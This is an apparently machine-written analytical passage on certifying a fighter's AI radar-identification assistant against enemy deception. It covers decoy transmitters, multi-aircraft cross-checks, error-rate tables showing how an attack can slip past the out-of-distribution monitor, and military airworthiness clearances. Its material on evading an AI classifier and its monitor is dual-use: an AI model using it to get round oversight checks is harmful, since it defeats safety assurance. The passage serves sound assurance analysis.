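### Checks that need a second sensor or aircraft

Position is one such measurement. The truck's transmitter is weaker than radar A's, so its signal at 20 km is only as strong as radar A's at 200 km. A single aircraft that receives this signal at 11 dB may reasonably conclude that a radar A is 200 km away.

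Two aircraft flying 10 km apart can tell a nearby source from a distant one. If the source is 20 km straight ahead of one of them, their directions to it differ by about 27 degrees. At 200 km, the difference is about 3 degrees. Even a crude direction finder can distinguish these. Once the aircraft know the source is only 20 km away, they can calculate that a real radar A should arrive at 31 dB, so this signal is 20 dB too weak. A real crew that turned its transmitter down by that much would lose more than two thirds of its detection range.

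The two aircraft can also compare when the signal peaks. If radar A's beam turns a full circle every three seconds, it passes the second aircraft about 0.22 seconds before or after the first, depending on which way it turns. If a truck imitates the sweep by making its signal stronger and weaker in all directions at once, each peak reaches both aircraft at practically the same moment. This check works only on radars with a steadily rotating beam, because a radar that steers its beam electronically can point it anywhere in any order.

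A camera or the fighter's own radar could look for the antenna and the missile launchers that should be nearby. Suppose a good imitation gets past the pulse monitor 95 per cent of the time, past a position check 40 per cent of the time and past a camera 30 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, it gets past all three 11 per cent of the time. But if each check raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of real radars, about 14 per cent of them will set off at least one false alarm.

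The chances may not be independent. Cloud can blind the camera just when the crew needs it, and a truck with a dummy antenna at a known missile site could pass both the position check and the camera check. The aircraft must also exchange their measurements by radio, which an enemy can jam and which may reveal the aircraft's positions.

The aircraft also need to share directions, times and signal strengths. If they all run the same assistant and share only the name it displays, they will all make the same mistake and appear to confirm it. Using different models on different aircraft would help somewhat. The ring adversary that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games won very few against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so a disagreement between programs would often have exposed it. However, humans have since beaten both of those programs with ring attacks, and an enemy could train against two models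 at once.

Cross-checks also make deception more expensive, even when they don't expose it. A transmitter on a truck is enough to imitate pulses, but a decoy that is consistent in every respect also needs more power, a suitable site, a convincing antenna and some way to imitate the sweep for several aircraft at once, so the enemy can field fewer of them. In the invented threat model, when trucks send one signal in ten, the assistant's worst-case error is about 30 per cent. If the aircraft flag nine tenths of those signals as doubtful, it falls to about 21 per cent. Most of the remaining error comes from the assistant's own weak spot, which checking the trucks doesn't fix.

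An enemy could still park an old but genuine radar A at a missile site that has no missiles left. Its pulses, position, signal strength and appearance would all be right, and the display would name it correctly. The crew could discover the deception only from intelligence about the missiles.

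## What does the certificate still claim when the enemy controls the conditions?

Approval of the radar assistant would rest on the conditional claim that its error rate is acceptable inside its ODD. EASA builds this condition into its safety assessment (Objective SA-01). The model should perform as well inside the ODD as it did in testing, and another part of the system has to take over and deliver a safe output when an input falls outside. EASA gives sensor limitations, sensor failures and a shift in operating conditions as examples of how that might happen.

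A pilot needs to know how often the display is wrong across all signals, inside and outside the domain. An enemy can greatly increase that error rate without making the certified error rate false.

### The four parts of the error rate

A signal is either inside or outside the domain, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't. The pilot relies on the fallback for flagged signals and on the assistant for the rest. As before, let π be the share of signals that are new, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false alarm rate. The total error rate is

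(1 − π)(1 − f) × e_in + (1 − π)f × e_fallback + πc × e_fallback + π(1 − c) × e_out.

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant much better than the one in the earlier examples is wrong on 0.1 per cent of signals inside its domain (e_in) and 50 per cent of those outside it (e_out). The fallback is wrong on 2 per cent of all signals. In peacetime, 2 per cent of signals are new, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. An enemy then makes 20 per cent of signals new and designs them so that the monitor catches only half of them.

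| Part | Error rate | Share of signals, peacetime | Errors, peacetime | Share of signals, attack | Errors, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, not flagged | 0.001 | 93.1% | 0.0009 | 76% | 0.0008 |
| Inside, flagged | 0.02 | 4.9% | 0.0010 | 4% | 0.0008 |
| Outside, detected | 0.02 | 1.9% | 0.0004 | 10% | 0.0020 |
| Outside, undetected | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 10% | 0.0500 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.0028 | 100% | 0.0536 |

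When the enemy both sends more new signals and makes them harder to detect, the total error rate rises from about 0.0028 to about 0.054, or 19 times. Sending more new signals alone would raise it to 0.010, and making them harder to detect alone would raise it to 0.007. The two changes multiply because most of the harm comes from new signals that the monitor misses, and the share of such signals grows a hundredfold.

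The certified figure of 0.001 stays true during the attack, and an inspector who retested the assistant on its original test data would find nothing wrong. But the pilot can't tell which signals are inside the domain. Of the names that appear without a warning, about one in 650 is wrong in peacetime and one in 17 during the attack.

Without the assistant, the pilot would have the fallback's error rate of 0.02. With it, the display's error rate is about one-seventh of the fallback's in peacetime and nearly three times the fallback's during the attack. When the monitor catches half of the new signals, the pilot is better off without the assistant once more than 7 per cent of signals are new. If the monitor still caught 95 per cent of new signals, the threshold would be 43 per cent.

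This comparison assumes that the fallback handles new signals as well as it handles old ones, which is optimistic if a hidden radar mode is also missing from the threat library. If the fallback gets more than about 36 per cent of the new signals wrong during the attack, the pilot should keep the assistant on, despite its poor results. EASA asks developers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. For a fighter, that check should include signals that neither version has seen.

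### Which side of the boundary an imitation is on

The truck that imitates radar A shows that the wording of the condition matters. If the certificate defines the domain only by the six measurements, the truck's signals fall inside it, and the claimed error rate of 0.001 becomes false as soon as trucks appear. If trucks send 5 per cent of the signals inside the domain, the error rate there is about 0.051.

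The certificate could add the condition that signals of each kind come from the same types of transmitter as in the training data. The truck is then outside the domain and the claim still holds, although the assistant cannot check the condition from the pulses. This wording is better because it states an assumption that intelligence staff can investigate and a commander can ask about. The figures in the table use this condition.

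An enemy who sends only signals from a weak spot also breaks the condition, because the mix of signals no longer matches the certified distribution. EASA notes that estimates of a model's error on unseen data are averages and that developers should take this into account. In its example safety assessment, the developer looks for regions of the ODD where errors are unusually common and proposes limits or design changes for them. The certificate could state the error rate in the worst region as well as the average, so that at least one published figure would still apply when an enemy concentrated on that region.

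EASA separates randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. It expects learning assurance to address the second kind, for instance by adding suitable training data. A hidden radar mode is also missing knowledge, but the enemy holds the data needed to train on it.

### Monitoring for slow change

EASA allows for conditions changing after approval. Under Objective SA-02, the developer identifies the data to record in service, so that engineers can check the ODD assumptions and spot trends that might lead to "safety margin erosion". Under SA-03, the developer sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For airworthiness, EASA suggests an approach based on certification maintenance requirements, which are periodic checks for hidden faults. Engineers then look for the cause of a problem, correct it and update the original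 safety analysis with the new data.

These provisions suit gradual decline, where last month's data is a good guide to next month's. But an enemy can change the signals overnight and time the change to do the most damage.

Averages over a long period are slow to show such a jump. Suppose the evaluation period is 30 days and the threshold is 5 per cent new signals. If the share rises overnight from 2 to 20 per cent, the 30-day average after one day is only 2.6 per cent. Even if the monitor recognises every new signal, the average passes the threshold only on the sixth day.

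A shorter period helps with the delay but not with signals the monitor misses. In the peacetime example, the monitor flags 6.8 per cent of all signals, mostly by mistake. During the attack it flags 14 per cent, so flags roughly double while errors rise 19-fold. If the enemy's signals were good enough that the monitor caught only a tenth of them, it would flag 6 per cent of all signals. The log would then look slightly better than in peacetime, even though the total error rate would be about 0.092.

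Correcting the fault is also slow by military standards. Under the civil airworthiness rules that EASA cites, engineers collect and analyse reports, investigate a possible problem, decide whether it is unsafe, choose a remedy and a deadline, and issue an airworthiness directive. This works when the fault stays the same until the remedy arrives, but an enemy may have switched to another deception by the time the directive appears.

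SA-02 and SA-03 are still worth keeping for a fighter, because its sensors age like an airliner's. An air force would have to add triggers that don't depend on a trend, such as one confirmed imitation or the loss of an aircraft with a copy of the model on board. Britain's Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) comes closer to this. Where an applicant can't show compliance because no suitable AI standard exists, the authority expects evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and continued monitoring for "counter-evidence" of safety, which can be a single event.

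The notice covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It would apply to an AI that manoeuvres a fighter, but perhaps not to one that only identifies radars. The authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed within a defined ODD, and it asks for the safety case to include the uncertainty in any risk estimate. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, the authority suggests that performing at least as well as that method may be an appropriate target. The invented assistant meets that target in peacetime but misses it during the attack.

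### Claims with an expiry date

One way to keep a certificate's claims accurate is to limit how long it lasts. British military aviation already does this for aircraft in general. An aircraft's Release To Service authorises it to fly and sets the limits for flying. The Military Aviation Authority's *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System*, a draft on which the authority consulted until August 2025, provides for a Clearance with Limited Evidence. The final rule, *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300*, reached Issue 9 on 28 November 2025, and its wording may differ from the draft.

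Engineers use this clearance when they lack a fully substantiated safety assessment but judge, on the balance of the evidence, that the aircraft still meets its safety target. Someone must review it at least every 12 months, and it lasts at most five years unless the authority's exception procedures apply. The draft does not let a project use the clearance to make up for unfinished certification, and a change to the aircraft's design must still go through certification, so a squadron couldn't use the clearance to put a retrained model into service without that step.

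The limited clearance was not written with AI in mind. Its time limits rest on the authority's expectation that evidence will accumulate until the project can obtain a full clearance, but evidence about an opponent also goes out of date. The European Defence Agency's working group notes that military missions require fast adaptation to new environments, which makes existing training data obsolete.

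If the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of invalidating the claim each month, the chance that it has failed after 12 months is 46 per cent. A monthly review would reduce the risk of relying on an invalid claim, but in wartime the enemy might invalidate it within days. An expiry date works better when combined with an event that can end the clearance early. For example, the assistant's clearance could last for three months or until analysts confirm a new radar mode in the region, whichever comes first.

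### Claims revised with each threat update

A second option is to issue a new claim whenever knowledge of the enemy changes, much as ground staff already revise mission data. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (2025), by Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, works through what this would involve for a hypothetical drone that recognises targets with an infrared camera. It concludes that the civil process is highly relevant, but that decoys, jammers and mission secrecy make the ODD hard to define.

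Their data requirements show how a claim could specify the enemy's methods. Decoys appear in 10 per cent of images in most of the data sets and in 40 per cent in the robustness test set. A developer could revise these shares, or add a new decoy type, after each intelligence report, and the certificate would state which version it covers.

De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest retraining the model on the ground, then certifying or qualifying it again. They expect more frequent updates than in civil aviation, so the standard they used, a draft of ED-324 from EUROCAE and SAE, might need changes. They also mention models that learn in service, which the draft does not cover.

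Their example also shows a gap in what a safety certificate covers. The drone's target recogniser gets level E, the lowest assurance level, because its errors have no effect on flight safety and a human operator makes the decisions. The engineers still recommend learning assurance for the sake of the mission. If a fighter's radar assistant were graded by its peacetime effects on safety, its certificate might contain no claim about the errors an enemy most wants to cause.

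European rules leave this grading to each country. As de Cacqueray and colleagues explain, the European Defence Agency developed the European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria to bring national practices closer together. The criteria are high-level and qualitative, and they refer to civil and military standards, which a national authority uses to set the requirements for a particular aircraft. De Cacqueray and colleagues think that adding EASA's AI specifications may not be enough, and that new military standards may have to cover mission criticality and robustness in combat. Until such standards exist, an authority that wants a claim about deception would have to write one itself.

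In the European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, the working group contrasts the static ODD of an airliner with a military ODD that is dynamic "as operated", because an enemy uses concealment and deception to manipulate the system. Military systems must therefore adapt their ODD. The group also expects AI to shift the balance of assurance from development towards run time, since engineers can check less in advance.

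Narrowing a domain is easier than widening it. An air force can narrow it within minutes, for example by excluding a region where a new radar mode has appeared. If the developer has separate test results for the remaining conditions, the claim for them needs only a new calculation. Widening the domain to include the new mode requires collecting signals, labelling them and running tests. If a system widened its own domain in flight, no evidence would support the claim for the added conditions. The working group's research topics include when an autonomous system may extend its ODD without direct human intervention.

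The white paper is inconsistent about how urgent the problem of deception is. A later passage treats deception of AI models as a "very remote concern" while basic abilities, such as driving across country without GPS, are still lacking. That may be reasonable for a land vehicle that can't yet do its job, but it is a weak reason to postpone the problem for fighters, which already carry AI in flight trials and whose opponents have practised electronic deception for decades.

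### American approval and adaptive adversaries

The United States accounts for enemy action in its approval rules for weapons. The National Academies cite Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for its mention of adversary action. The directive requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a system works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive also requires the military departments to design AI in these weapons to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing.

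The Department of Defense's 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that systems worked against adaptive adversaries, but it did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) called the new wording on confidence a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test can ensure success against every adaptation. The phrase about countermeasures works as a rough threat model, although somebody still has to decide which countermeasures are practicable.

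The directive ties approval of an autonomous weapon to specific assumptions about the enemy. Three senior officials review the weapon before formal development, and three review it again before it enters service. A modified version needs both reviews again if the expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This rule applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy changes but the weapon does not, the military departments and two Pentagon offices arrange monitoring under a separate provision to identify when a changed environment calls for more testing.

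Most AI systems that advise pilots would not need the senior review. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in armed platforms with people on board, so it could apply to an AI that helps a fighter pilot choose targets. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, and it may not cover an assistant that only warns of radars. If it doesn't, that assistant's approval would depend on ordinary procurement and airworthiness rules.

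These rules may change. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported action in Congress, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

### Flying without the claim

When an air force knows that the claim no longer holds but wants to use the assistant anyway, the honest course is to withdraw the claim and have a commander accept the risk openly. The Military Aviation Authority's procedure for this is the Operational Emergency Clearance, which applies when using an aircraft is likely to carry a greater risk to life than its safety target allows.

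The steps separate the engineering judgement from the decision to take the risk. Engineers under the Type Airworthiness Authority, the official responsible for that aircraft type's safety, analyse the hazards. The Release To Service Authority then authorises the clearance, but it has no effect until the operating duty holder, a senior officer in the chain that owns the risk, reviews the safety statement and enables the clearance for a given activity and a defined period. Crews may use it under actual or potential enemy action, in other life-threatening emergencies, in training for either, or in trials and other work on contingency plans. As with clearances based on limited evidence, someone must review it at least every 12 months.

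The invented error rates can illustrate how an air force might choose a clearance. Suppose it calculates that a total error rate of up to 0.01 keeps the risk to life within its target. If a few trials after a new radar mode appears suggest a rate of 0.007, a clearance with limited evidence might be suitable. If they suggest 0.054, only an emergency clearance would do, and the commander should first ask whether crews would be safer with the assistant off.

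Partial limits may be more useful than a choice between on and off. The British draft allows a release to state that crews must not rely on part of a system, or on the system in some conditions. One of its examples is a moving map that crews must not use as their only source of position. A release for the assistant could state that crews must not rely on it to identify a signal as harmless. A stricter label, "switch-on only", lets crews run the equipment in flight without relying on it at all. An air force could use that label to collect data on a new model during real missions.

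Breaking Defense reported that the US Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive one or both senior reviews of an autonomous weapon "in cases of urgent military need". The British procedure is the better model for cockpit AI because it ties the added risk to a stated activity and a period.

### Who decides that the boundary has been crossed

Aircrew can't make this decision alone. The British draft requires limits that they can observe on their displays and controls, or keep to by following a procedure. An altitude limit meets this requirement, but a rule to use the assistant only while signals match the training distribution does not, because the pilot can't see whether they match. Someone has to translate that rule into an instruction such as "do not rely on the assistant within 200 km of this coast until further notice".

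The decision therefore splits into several that different people can make. The division below is a proposal based on the British roles.

| Decision | Who makes it | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to trust one answer | The monitor, by a preset rule, and then the pilot | Within seconds | The signal, the monitor's score and threshold, the name displayed, the pilot's response |
| Whether the enemy has changed its behaviour | Intelligence and reprogramming staff | Between flights | The signals compared, the true sender if known, the confidence in that judgement |
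| Whether the certified claim still applies | The airworthiness engineers and the release authority | Within hours, by triggers set in advance | The condition that failed, the new error estimate, the limits imposed |
| Whether to use the assistant anyway | The operating duty holder | Before the next mission | The operation, the period, the reason, the risk of flying without it |

Squadron staff should be able to suspend the assistant without waiting for the engineers to prove that the claim has failed. Restoring it should require the release authority's approval. Pilots will lose some useful advice after false alarms, but a squadron under pressure to fly has reasons to explain a warning away, and the developer has commercial reasons to do the same.

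The triggers can't rely on the monitor's flags alone, because 93 per cent of the errors in the attack example come from signals that the monitor missed. A better test is to pick 100 unflagged signals at random and have analysts establish what sent them. In the invented example, the probability that at least two of the 100 names are wrong would be 98 per cent during the attack and 1 per cent in peacetime. But analysts can't trace every signal, and the best imitations are likely to be among those they can't.

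The aircraft therefore has to record ordinary signals as well as suspicious ones. It should keep the individual pulses, since the six measurements may omit the feature that distinguishes a new mode. If 20 radars each sent 10,000 pulses a second and each pulse took 20 bytes, the recorder would store about 14 gigabytes an hour. Each record must also include the versions of the model and mission data in use and the answer the fallback would have given. Without that answer, nobody can later tell whether the crew would have been better off with the assistant switched off.

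EASA requires developers to protect the integrity of recorded data, and the American directive requires the Pentagon's operational test office to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. The British draft adds a register entry for each emergency or limited clearance, listing the aircraft or operations covered, the review date and the arrangements for withdrawing the clearance. These records will still have a gap in wartime, because if an aircraft is shot down before it sends its data by radio, the record of the signals that misled its pilot is lost.
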